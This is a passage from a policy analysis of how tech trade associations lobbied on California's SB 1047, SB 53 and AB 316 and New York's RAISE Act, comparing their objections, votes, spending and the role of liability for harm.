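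It is unclear how much responsibility the associations had for the proposal. Dayen reported that Tech:NYC and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that her text gave Tech:NYC exactly what it had asked for. But supporters of the bill had raised money for her too. According to Lapowsky, an event Bores held raised $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that donations did not affect government decisions.

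Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC had told legislators it preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, and that Hochul's proposal ignored these preferences. Tech:NYC declined to comment. The sources were anonymous and disliked the proposal, so they had a reason to portray Hochul as more extreme than the industry. If they were right, though, Hochul's office did not simply give Tech:NYC what it wanted, but chose to copy SB 53 wholesale when the association would have accepted keeping some of the RAISE Act's wording.

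When she signed the bill, Hochul explained her changes in a memorandum, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, saying that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". NetChoice had made much the same complaint in June. Hochul's rewrite followed SB 53, which leaves each developer to decide how safe a model must be, so it mainly removed the vague safety standards instead of making them more specific.

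### What Bores and Gounardes kept

Legislative leaders rejected a straight copy of SB 53, and for some days a veto looked likely. One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between a veto and the proposal, because the largest developers already had to obey the same rules in California. Repeating them in New York would mainly have let a second attorney general enforce them. Gounardes and Bores wanted to treat SB 53 as a minimum and add to it.

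The sponsors succeeded in part. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that the final deal restored the 72-hour deadline, which also applies when a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. The sponsors also obtained a new oversight office, funded by the developers, with power to make rules. Their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), adds that the maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million, three times what Hochul had offered and a tenth of what the legislature had passed.

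Some of the New York sponsors' gains came from changing a few words. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches various risks, while New York's law requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles them. The sponsors thus restored something close to wording that Wiener had removed from SB 53 after CalChamber's coalition objected to it in July 2025. The change could matter because developers must comply with their own frameworks, and a detailed promise is easier to enforce than a general one. Lawyers may consider the difference minor, however. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that the two laws require as identical.

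The sponsors did not get back the release ban, the test of computing costs, or the rule on distilled models. As a result, Chinese companies that earn less than their American rivals may escape most of the act. A trace of the old duty of care remains in the chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. In its statement of legislative intent, legislators wrote that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A statement of intent doesn't create a duty, although a court might use it to interpret one.

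The table sets the main objections against what happened to them. "Before the vote" refers to the amendments of June 2025.

| Objection | Who raised it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Annual independent audits | May coalition | Removed before the vote |
| Fines based on computing costs | May coalition | Fixed maximums before the vote, then lower ones in the final deal |
| Loss of the right to waive or shift liability | CCIA | Removed before the vote |
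| Responsibility for outsiders' misuse | May coalition, CCIA, NetChoice, AI Alliance | Narrowed before the vote; general duty to prevent harm removed in the final deal |
| Vague standards of reasonableness | NetChoice, AI Alliance | Mostly removed in the final deal |
| Threshold based on computing power | AI Alliance | Kept, with a revenue test for most duties |
| Conflict with other states' rules | May coalition, NetChoice, Tech:NYC | Largely met by using SB 53 as the base |
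| Compelled disclosure of risks | NetChoice | Refused; the final act requires more disclosure |
| Regulate misuse instead of models | May coalition | Refused |

The associations had the most success opposing rules about preventing harm and the least opposing disclosure rules. NetChoice's constitutional argument was the least successful, because the rewritten act added a requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments, which are closer to the kind of opinion about potential harm that the Ninth Circuit considered.

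### From criticism to thanks

Tech:NYC welcomed the result within hours. On 19 December, it called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" and thanked Hochul for her leadership. Six months earlier, it had said the legislation "misses the mark" and would burden start-ups. Its December statement did not mention start-ups or the duties that went beyond SB 53. Tech:NYC was now judging the act mostly by whether a company could follow one set of rules in both states.

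American Innovators Network, the start-up lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was less satisfied. Its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, had urged New Yorkers to tell Hochul to veto the bill and warned that it would hand much of the market to established companies. After the signing, the group's director, Vanessa Day, said in the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that the group shared the act's aim of making AI more transparent and appreciated Hochul's amendments. It still worried about a patchwork of state laws and wanted a federal framework.

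Day credited the amendments with recognising the needs of "Little Tech", the group's name for start-ups. The most likely reason is the revenue test, though she didn't name it. A venture capital firm may well invest in a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it sells anything. The final act spares such a company most of the duties the legislature's version would have imposed.

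Both groups now accepted a disclosure law they might have fought a year earlier, but the alternative was a stricter bill that both houses had already passed. Their statements are good evidence that they preferred Hochul's version to the legislature's, but not that either group would have supported a disclosure bill if there had been no stricter one.

Hochul described the act in terms similar to Tech:NYC's, saying in IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that it created a "unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Bores, by contrast, told City & State that the deal proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" that some in the industry had claimed it was.

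### Registration and reporting since 2026

The chapter amendment that Hochul signed in March 2026 put the deal into law. Most of the remaining decisions now belong to the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers in New York and has an aggressive record on cybersecurity. Its new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, had been head of compliance at an AI security company. Hochul announced the appointment on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the act was due to take effect.

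DIGIT opened an online portal on 10 November for large frontier developers, which must register by 1 January 2027. To operate a frontier model in the state, they must register and pay a share of the office's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially. In May 2025, the associations had warned of a system in which companies needed approval to release a model. The final act doesn't create one, since it doesn't require the state to judge whether a model is safe, but its registration rule is closer to a licence than anything in the bill they opposed.

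The public will see little of what developers report. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The sponsors said in December that the act "expands access" to these reports, but this seems to mean access for officials. Davis Wright Tremaine note that the department may pass reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general. From 2028 it must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. These terms give associations that worried about helping competitors or hackers less reason to object to reporting.

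Large developers can also ask the office to let them submit their summaries of risks from internally used models less often than quarterly, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises them to consider doing so. New York, like California, may also let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own.

The office's power to make rules is a larger uncertainty for the industry, because the office could add requirements without another legislative vote. DIGIT will also recommend changes to the act. Hochul said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", an idea that CalChamber's coalition spent much of 2024 opposing in SB 1047. The associations therefore have good reason to lobby the office, but so far there is little public evidence that they have commented on its rules.

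On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office had already publicized a portal for whistleblowers at technology companies, although legislators had removed whistleblower protections from the bill.

The federal government may still intervene. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the act, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine regards the New York and California laws as likely targets. When Hochul attacked Trump's approach in September, a White House official responded to Spangler with the same argument NetChoice had put first in its veto request, that state laws were creating a conflicting patchwork.

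### The US Chamber and New York City's bills

By October 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce was using the RAISE Act as an argument against further regulation. New York City's council held a hearing on ten AI proposals on 5 October. In written testimony for the Chamber, Tomkowitz (2026) told the council that it should assess whether the city's bills were necessary, because the state had recently enacted the RAISE Act. He also warned that separate city rules could conflict with state, federal and international ones.

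The Chamber did not endorse the act, and Tomkowitz's argument doesn't depend on supporting it. A state law that applies to a handful of developers is useful to cite when a city proposes rules for many more businesses. In 2024 the Chamber told Newsom that a state law on frontier models was premature, but two years later it treated such a law as a reason for a city to wait.

This is a weak argument against most of the city's proposals. The RAISE Act deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models and doesn't regulate chatbots, AI advertisements or deepfakes, which several of the council's bills covered. Tomkowitz made a better case against the bills' definitions, which he said were broad enough to include ordinary customer service tools. He also objected that businesses would have to comply with standards the city had yet to write.

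The overlap is greater for a proposal that would require a third party to validate AI systems before anyone could sell or use them. Tomkowitz said this could function as a pre-approval system, and recommended replacing it with risk assessments and documentation for clearly defined high-risk uses. He supported transparency about AI incidents if companies had enough time to verify the facts, but opposed private lawsuits and whistleblower bounties. The Chamber did support protecting employees and contractors who report genuine public safety concerns in good faith, a protection the RAISE Act lacks.

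## How much weaker the opposition to the transparency bills was

By most visible measures, the associations fought SB 53 less hard than SB 1047. But most of the opponents who dropped out were start-ups and politicians, so the associations' opposition weakened less than the fall in the number of opponents suggests. They opposed the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed almost as strongly as they had opposed SB 1047.

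The last column of the table covers reactions to the text that Hochul and the legislature agreed on in December 2025. "None known" means only that no public record of a reaction has been found.

| Measure | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Nearly all "oppose" | Five associations "oppose", four "oppose unless amended" | Outright opposition | Tech:NYC welcomed it |
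| Opponents on record | 159, of which 12 were associations | 9, all associations | 8 signatories, of which 5 were associations | None known |
| Associations' veto requests | At least four letters | Two associations, according to a press report | CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress | None known |
| Organisations testifying against | 11 associations and a start-up (June 2024) | 4 associations (September 2025) | No hearing recorded | No hearing recorded |
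| Committee vote | Assembly privacy committee, 8–0 | Assembly privacy committee, 12–1 | Senate Rules Committee, 20–0 | Not comparable |
| Final floor votes | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 | Assembly 59–7, Senate 29–8 | Senate 58–1 | Not comparable |
| Associations' lobbying costs | No figure for the bill | No figure for the bill | No figure for the bill | No figure for the bill |
| Campaigns aimed at the public | Chamber of Progress web page | None known | American Innovators Network web page | None known |
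| Prominent Democrats against | Pelosi, two other members of Congress, San Francisco's mayor | None known | None known | None known |
| Election money linked to the bill | None known | Super PACs, loosely | Leading the Future, against Bores | Leading the Future, against Bores |

### Who put their names to the opposition

On 28 August 2024, Senate staff listed 159 opponents of SB 1047 in an analysis that appears on the news organisation CalMatters' page about the bill, *SB 1047* (2024). Only 12 were trade or business associations. Most of the others were start-ups, but they also included several think tanks, the investor Y Combinator and London Breed, then mayor of San Francisco. A year later, the Senate's floor analysis of SB 53 listed eight opponents, all of them associations. It omitted Chamber of Progress, which the Assembly privacy committee listed as an opponent two days later, bringing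 the total to nine.

The total therefore fell by 94 percent, while the number of associations fell from 12 to 9. Seven of the 12 opposed both bills, while the other five, including SIIA and the manufacturers' association, opposed only the first. BSA and the Los Angeles County Business Federation joined the opposition to the second.

Neither list is complete. The one for SB 1047 omits the US Chamber, NetChoice and the Bay Area Council, although all three had asked Newsom for a veto, so the true drop among associations was somewhat larger. Staff also listed the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent of SB 1047. It signed CalChamber's veto request nine days later, so it was an opponent by then. Y Combinator funds many young companies, and many of the start-ups' names may have come from one campaign, since a founder can sign a letter in a minute.

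Floor analyses also list outright and conditional opponents under one heading. This hides the clearest change between the two years, which is that CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and the Insights Association moved to conditional opposition. Chamber of Progress, Silicon Valley Leadership Group and CTA opposed both bills outright.

New York has no equivalent list, so the best substitute is the coalition letter of May 2025. It had eight signatories, as did the joint letter that asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. CalChamber's coalition had 14 at its peak, but it included local chambers and other Californian groups with no reason to lobby in Albany.

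The associations had far more help from politicians against SB 1047 in 2024 than against SB 53. In its floor alert, CalChamber quoted Nancy Pelosi, who said many in Congress considered SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two other Democratic members of Congress from California. No comparable group of Democrats seems to have opposed SB 53, which the California Democratic Party supported.

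It is harder to show that the associations recruited these politicians. The associations quoted them but may not have persuaded them, and the critics in Congress had their own sources. In their letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats relied partly on testimony from a committee hearing in October 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047.

### Veto requests

The associations sent Newsom at least four letters asking him to veto SB 1047. For SB 53, the evidence is Lima-Strong's report that CCIA and Chamber of Progress wanted a veto. Associations were still requesting vetoes of other AI and social media bills in September 2025. CCIA and others sent CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025) on 19 September. Ten days later, NetChoice asked for vetoes of five bills, according to Daily Journal's *Tech groups press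 Newsom to veto more AI and social media bills* (2025). SB 53 was not one of them, but this proves little because Newsom signed it that day.

The signatories of the letter on AB 1064 said they appreciated the amendments, which had generally improved the bill, and then asked Newsom to veto it. CCIA also thanked Wiener that month for his amendments to SB 53, but it may have been no more willing to accept that bill than AB 1064.

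### Two hearings

The Assembly privacy committee heard SB 1047 on 18 June 2024. Each side had two main witnesses, with two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). CalChamber's lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, expressed "strong opposition" and spent her time on specific complaints, including the thresholds, the penalties, the shutdown rule and developers' liability for misuse by others. The committee had produced a long set of amendments only a day or so earlier, and she said CalChamber was still reading them.

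The other witness, who ran a weather-forecasting company in San Diego, conceded that the bill wouldn't cover its current model, but feared that larger models the company might build on could be shut down. Lobbyists for ten more organisations then gave their positions, including TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and the National Federation of Independent Business. Only BSA and California Life Sciences said they were opposed "unless amended".

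Legislators questioned the opponents closely. Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat who said the committee had been hearing about nothing else for six months, asked what would happen if the bill slowed AI development. Josh Hoover, a Republican, asked what a better balance would look like. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked why companies that would have to obey the European Union's AI Act couldn't assess risks for California as well. Daylami replied that CalChamber hadn't had time to compare the amended bill with the European law.

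The committee also heard from Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities and took no position on the bill. He estimated that such tests took a few weeks and cost from hundreds of thousands to several million dollars. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be a few percent at most.

The committee's hearing on SB 53 on 11 September 2025 was very different, although the time limits were the same. The committee was hearing the bill for a second time because Wiener had substantially changed the text on the Assembly floor. Two of the bill's sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, testified in favour. Lobbyists for the third sponsor, the Secure AI Project, and for Anthropic and the philanthropic group Omidyar Network then added their support.

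This time Daylami spoke first for the opponents and said she would be very brief. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), she told the committee that CalChamber was still opposed unless amended and that its remaining concerns were in its letter. She thanked Wiener for his work since she had last testified, and the staff for including those concerns in their analysis at such short notice. Robert Boykin of TechNet agreed and also thanked Wiener. Naomi Padron of CCIA echoed them both. Alicia Priego of Chamber of Progress spoke last and aligned her group with "our fellow associations".

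None of the four described any objection aloud, and no legislator asked them a question. Diane Dixon, the Republican vice chair, put the sceptical questions to Wiener. She asked how legislators could know that the bill wouldn't stifle innovation, what the worst case was, and whether malicious people would obey the law. Wiener answered that the bill was "very light touch" and mainly about transparency. He said developers could design their models to make misuse harder, but admitted that someone could always ignore the law.

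Finally, Dixon asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them and noted that they weren't there. Dixon presumably meant companies such as Google and Meta, since Anthropic's lobbyist had just supported the bill. Joe Patterson, another Republican, asked how the law would reach companies outside California, and Wiener replied that it applied to anyone doing business in the state. The committee then passed the bill 12–1.

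Comparing the two hearings makes the associations' opposition seem to have softened more than it did. In June 2024 the committee was rewriting SB 1047, and two more Assembly committees had yet to consider it, so a forceful witness might still have changed the text. In September 2025 the Assembly was a day away from voting on SB 53. There was almost no time for another amendment, because the session was about to end and California requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the last vote. The staff had already printed the coalition's objections, so Daylami would have gained little by reading them out.

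Chamber of Progress's testimony understated its opposition to SB 53. It opposed the bill outright and reportedly wanted a veto, but at the committee hearing it only endorsed the remarks of three associations that opposed the bill conditionally. Wiener told Dixon that the groups she had heard from "still oppose the bill unless amended", which was true of only those three.

### Votes

Committee votes don't measure the strength of an association's lobbying. One member of the privacy committee voted against SB 53 in September 2025, and none had voted against SB 1047, but three Republicans, Patterson, Dixon and Hoover, had withheld their votes on SB 1047. Withholding a vote hurts a bill as much as opposing it, because a bill in California needs a majority of all members, present or not.

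Their reasons may have had little to do with SB 1047. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024) shows that the same three members also withheld their votes that day on SB 942, a bill about identifying AI-generated content.

The Assembly's floor votes differ more. It passed SB 1047 by 48–16 and SB 53 by 59–7. Same-day tallies can be unreliable. Wiener's office announced 49–15 for SB 1047, and Senate staff first recorded 45–7 for SB 53. Seven of the 16 members who voted against SB 1047 were Democrats, including Irwin, who had voted for it in committee in June. The bill's critics may therefore have changed at least one mind, but the bill still passed with seven more votes than it needed.

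The Senate's final votes on the two bills were almost the same, at 29–8 for SB 53 and, according to CalChamber (2024), 30–9 for SB 1047. The Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025, but that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and the CalCompute cluster. Wiener didn't add the disclosure duties until July, so the May vote wasn't on a transparency bill.

The New York vote was the most lopsided. PolicyRisk's totals imply that the state Senate passed the RAISE Act 58–1, although the associations had told its leaders that they opposed the bill outright. The votes on all three bills are therefore a poor guide to how hard the associations lobbied. Legislators may have counted on the governor to deal with the industry's complaints, or may have found them unconvincing.

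### Money from associations, companies and investors

Both states require organisations that employ lobbyists to report what they spend and which bills they lobby on, but these reports rarely split the spending by bill. An association that works on dozens of bills in Sacramento can report one total for all of them, so its filing shows that it lobbied on SB 53 but not how much it spent on the bill. There are no reliable public figures for what the associations spent on each of SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They may have spent less on the two later bills, but this has not been tested.

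Most of the evidence of heavy spending concerns companies and investors rather than trade associations. *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (Bloomberg Government, 3 December 2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. Both houses had voted on the bill long before the article appeared, and it went to Governor Hochul six days afterward (Open States, 2025), so any lobbying that autumn would have been aimed at her and at the terms of a deal. The sponsors' announcement on the New York State Senate's website says lobbyists and venture capitalists spent "millions" to kill or weaken the bill. It gives no breakdown, and the sponsors, who had just won, had a reason to make their opponents look strong.

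GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* describes a last-ditch, multimillion-dollar industry campaign against SB 53 and names Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. If they were, they made their case somewhere other than the September hearing. But the millions in the article went to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates, and that don't testify or negotiate amendments. The prospect of industry spending in the next election may well influence legislators, but that money isn't a measure of lobbying on SB 53, and none of it is known to have come from TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress or CalChamber.

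The link between election money and a bill is much closer in New York. A super PAC called Leading the Future made Bores, who was running for Congress, its first named target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported the RAISE Act and so is not neutral, says the super PAC was spending millions against him, with personal backing from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The group names investors and company executives as backers, but no trade association.

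Leading the Future could not have changed the legislature's vote on the RAISE Act, because it began its campaign against Bores, the act's sponsor, months later. It might have made Hochul more cautious, or made legislators elsewhere more reluctant to sponsor a similar bill. The campaign continued after the act had been softened, because it targeted Bores's career.

There are no reliable advertising figures for any of the three bills. The associations had at least one public campaign page against SB 1047, Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. It listed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz under "Industry Groups", next to TechNet and CCIA. The same firm backed the page that American Innovators Network ran against the RAISE Act. Web pages are cheap, so neither page is evidence of a large budget.

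Spending needs to be separated by source because the same company can pay an association's dues, employ its own lobbyists and donate to a super PAC. If large companies moved money from dues to their own lobbyists and super PACs between 2024 and 2025, the associations would have looked less active while the industry as a whole spent more. There is no direct evidence that they did, but Meta and OpenAI reportedly opposed SB 53, so the associations' polite tone may not reflect the attitude of the whole industry.

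### Effort, demands, allies and effect

The associations probably put less effort into stopping SB 53 in its last weeks than they had put into stopping SB 1047. They sent fewer veto requests and said almost nothing at the final hearing. The difference is less obvious earlier that summer, because CalChamber's coalition and BSA both wrote long, detailed letters. Within a week of the RAISE Act's passage, CCIA and NetChoice had each written separately to request a veto, and Gounardes had not seen such intense lobbying in two years. That effort does not seem half-hearted, although neither TechNet nor the US Chamber is known to have joined it.

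There is strong evidence that some associations softened their demands on SB 53. Of the seven that had opposed SB 1047 outright and returned in 2025, four now named changes that would satisfy them. BSA moved in the opposite direction. In New York, the associations did not soften their demands before the vote, and even CCIA named no changes that would satisfy it. Tech:NYC was more flexible, and by autumn it was asking New York to adopt SB 53's text.

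The trade associations had far fewer allies against SB 53 than against SB 1047. The start-ups, academics and Democrats in Congress who had made opposition to SB 1047 look widespread mostly stayed out of the debate over SB 53. Their absence may have hurt the associations more than the associations' own change of tone, because a governor can more easily dismiss nine trade groups when a former Speaker of the House has not joined them. The RAISE Act as passed also lacked prominent Democratic critics, but its opponents included the AI Alliance, a start-up lobby and wealthy investors.

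The RAISE Act as enacted had almost no visible opposition. This is limited evidence of how trade associations viewed it, because defeating the chapter amendment in early 2026 would have left the stricter version as law.

The associations lost every floor vote on all three bills, so whether they had less effect in 2025 depends on how one weighs a veto against changes to a bill's text. Only SB 1047 was vetoed, but SB 53 reached Newsom with several of the changes the associations had asked for, and Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act six months after they lost in the Senate by 57 votes.

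## Whether liability for harm explains the difference

CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and the Insights Association named changes to SB 53 that would have satisfied them, which they had not done when they opposed SB 1047 the year before. The obvious explanation is that SB 1047 made developers liable for harm and SB 53 did not. On this view, companies can accept having to publish documents, but not having to pay for a disaster that someone else caused with their model.

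### Why the same average cost can be much worse

A company can predict roughly what a disclosure duty will cost. It pays people to write the documents, and if it breaks the rules it pays a fine with a fixed maximum. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The cost of liability for harm is harder to predict, because the payment grows with the damage, and whether the company pays depends on what other people do with its model and how a court later judges its precautions.

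The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of breaking a disclosure law, and a court would then impose the full $1 million penalty. The expected cost (the probability multiplied by the amount) is $100,000 a year. If the same developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion in damages under a liability law, the expected cost is also $100,000 a year.

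A finance director would not treat these two risks as equal. A company with $500 million in revenue can easily pay $1 million, but $1 billion could bankrupt it. The liability estimate could also be much further off. The expected cost rises by $100,000 if the chance of a disclosure violation is 20 percent rather than 10 percent, but by $900,000 if the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. In 2024 nobody could tell which of the two disaster figures was closer, because no disaster of this kind had happened.

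Companies usually buy insurance against rare, large losses. That would have been difficult here, so a developer might have had to carry much of the risk itself. Insurers set premiums from past claims and rely on their customers not all claiming at once, but a flaw in one popular model could lead to claims against many businesses in the same week. SB 1047 would also have allowed punitive damages, which California doesn't let insurers pay.

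Legal uncertainty makes this worse. A company knows whether it has published its safety framework on time, but it doesn't know whether a court will call $50 million of testing reasonable care after an attack that the tests failed to anticipate. The risk also lasts a long time, since a developer can't recall an open-weight model. In its veto request, California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the coalition complained about having to answer for what a third party might do "years, if not decades, down the line".

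However, the example makes the explanation look stronger than it is, because a developer could already owe $1 billion under ordinary tort law. SB 1047 would have made it more likely that somebody would sue and win. If existing law accounted for half of the risk in the example, the bill would have added $50,000 a year to the expected cost, and the worst case would have been much the same without it. There is also little evidence that the associations were thinking about insurance, which the coalition didn't mention to Newsom.

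OpenAI's support for Illinois's SB 3444 in 2026 is better evidence that developers want protection from liability. The bill would shield developers that did not cause a critical harm intentionally or recklessly, so a merely careless developer would owe nothing (Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026)). According to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026), the shield would cover disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of damage. In return, a developer would publish a safety plan. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil told Munis that this was a very weak requirement in exchange for near-total protection. California's SB 813 began in 2025 with a similar exchange, offering developers civil immunity if a private body certified their models (Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)).

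OpenAI was evidently willing to accept a disclosure duty if it came with protection from disaster claims. TechNet, to which OpenAI belongs, seems to have been less keen. Cutinello reported that when SB 3444 came up in Springfield, TechNet's Jarrett Catlin warned that state laws like those in Illinois were creating a patchwork. That was an unenthusiastic response to a bill that would have removed most of the liability the associations had complained about in California, though it isn't a recorded position against the bill.

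### New York with and without the deployment ban

The RAISE Act comes closest to an experiment on this question, because its text changed while the state, the sponsors and the subject stayed the same. CCIA wanted a veto of the version that included a deployment ban and could hold developers responsible for misuse by outsiders. Tech:NYC welcomed the final version, which had neither provision.

The timing of the changes supports the liability explanation. Legislators removed the annual audits before they voted, yet CCIA and NetChoice still asked for a veto. (*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) incorrectly says that New York passed an audit requirement and dropped it later.) The audits therefore can't explain the veto requests, but the deployment ban and the duty to prevent harm could, since they were among the largest remaining differences between the New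 York bill and SB 53.

But Hochul's deal also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, introduced the revenue test and removed the rule on distilled models. By December, SB 53 already required most of the same documents from the largest developers, so a second set of duties would have added little to their burden, whatever they thought about liability.

No single association complained about liability in June and then expressed relief in December. CCIA has no known public reaction to the final text. Tech:NYC, the only association known to have changed its mind in public, went from complaining about compliance burdens to praising the alignment with California. Its December statement didn't mention liability or the deployment ban. This omission is only weak evidence that liability didn't matter to it, since an association that welcomes a compromise has little reason to list the clauses it is glad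 to see gone.

### Penalties and disclosure in the objections to SB 53

The associations had quite a lot of complaints about SB 53's disclosure duties, whereas one would expect few if fear of large losses had driven the opposition to SB 1047. Of the eleven main requests in BSA's letter and the letters that committee staff printed, three concerned disclosure, two concerned penalties and only one concerned models that others had modified.

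The coalition also called a $1 million fine excessive, although its largest members earn that much in minutes. This suggests that associations will object even to a small, capped penalty.

Counting the requests gives trivial and fundamental ones the same weight. Their content supports the liability explanation better than their number does. The coalition asked Wiener to require less detail, but it didn't ask him to drop the duty to publish. Its requests on penalties also fit the cost reasoning. It wanted a right to cure, which would have let companies fix most mistakes without paying a penalty and made the law's cost almost entirely predictable.

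Chamber of Progress's position is harder to explain this way, because it feared that published reports would help competitors and attackers. Neither a cap on fines nor the absence of liability reduces that risk.

Investors and companies that criticised SB 53 in their own names had other complaints. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted lawmakers to target harmful uses of AI instead of dictating how people build it. It also quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who wanted national rules. Neither quotation mentions the fines. Both complaints apply equally to a disclosure bill and a liability bill, so they can't explain why an association would oppose one less than the other.

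### AB 316, a bill about liability alone

While considering SB 53, the California Legislature also considered AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Maggy Krell that dealt only with liability. AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. It imposes no reporting duties or fines, and it applies to every kind of AI, not just frontier models.

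To win a negligence case in California, an injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Staff gave an example in California Legislature's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). A company sells navigation software for self-driving cars without testing how it handles road closures, and a car speeds up at a closure and hits a pedestrian. Without AB 316, the company might argue that the software's decision to accelerate was an independent cause that broke the causal link between the skipped tests and the injury. AB 316 bars that argument, but the company can still argue that the carmaker was partly at fault for not fitting a manual override.

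The defence was mostly theoretical. In the best-known attempt at something similar, Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions after the chatbot had promised a passenger a discount that wasn't available. The airline lost and had to pay about $800.

CalChamber, TechNet and Chamber of Progress nevertheless opposed AB 316, according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 6 May. TechNet told the committee that the bill risked "imposing a strict liability for any harm allegedly associated with AI". Staff replied that the bill didn't alter the basis for liability. Chamber of Progress predicted a flood of lawsuits against AI companies at every level, which would discourage investment.

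These positions are the best evidence for the liability explanation. In May, CalChamber and TechNet opposed outright a bill whose main provision was one sentence about liability. In July, they took the softer position of "oppose unless amended" on SB 53, a long bill with many publishing and reporting duties. The same legislature considered both bills in the same session, so Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the general politics of AI in 2025 can't easily explain the difference.

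Their opposition to AB 316 was not strong, though. By 24 June, Chamber of Progress was no longer among the opponents listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). CalChamber and TechNet wrote jointly that they understood the bill's purpose but worried that courts would interpret it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Committee staff thought the bill already allowed such evidence, but on 2 September the Senate added a clause that made this explicit.

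Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still listed both associations as opponents on that date. Eight days later, Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025) told Newsom that the Senate's amendments had "removed opposition". The institute had an incentive to say so as a sponsor of the bill, but its claim is consistent with the final votes, which were 38–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, and no association is known to have asked him for a veto.

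The clause that seems to have settled the matter lets a developer argue that other people were at fault. That fits the coalition's main complaint about SB 1047, which was that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did. But AB 316 adds very little liability. It removes one untested argument, and the injured person must still prove everything else. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought the bill might help plaintiffs win more often and might raise insurance costs for public agencies, but couldn't say by how much. The mild opposition to AB 316 is therefore a poor guide to how the associations would treat a bill that let the state sue for the full damage from a disaster.

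### Audits without liability in Illinois

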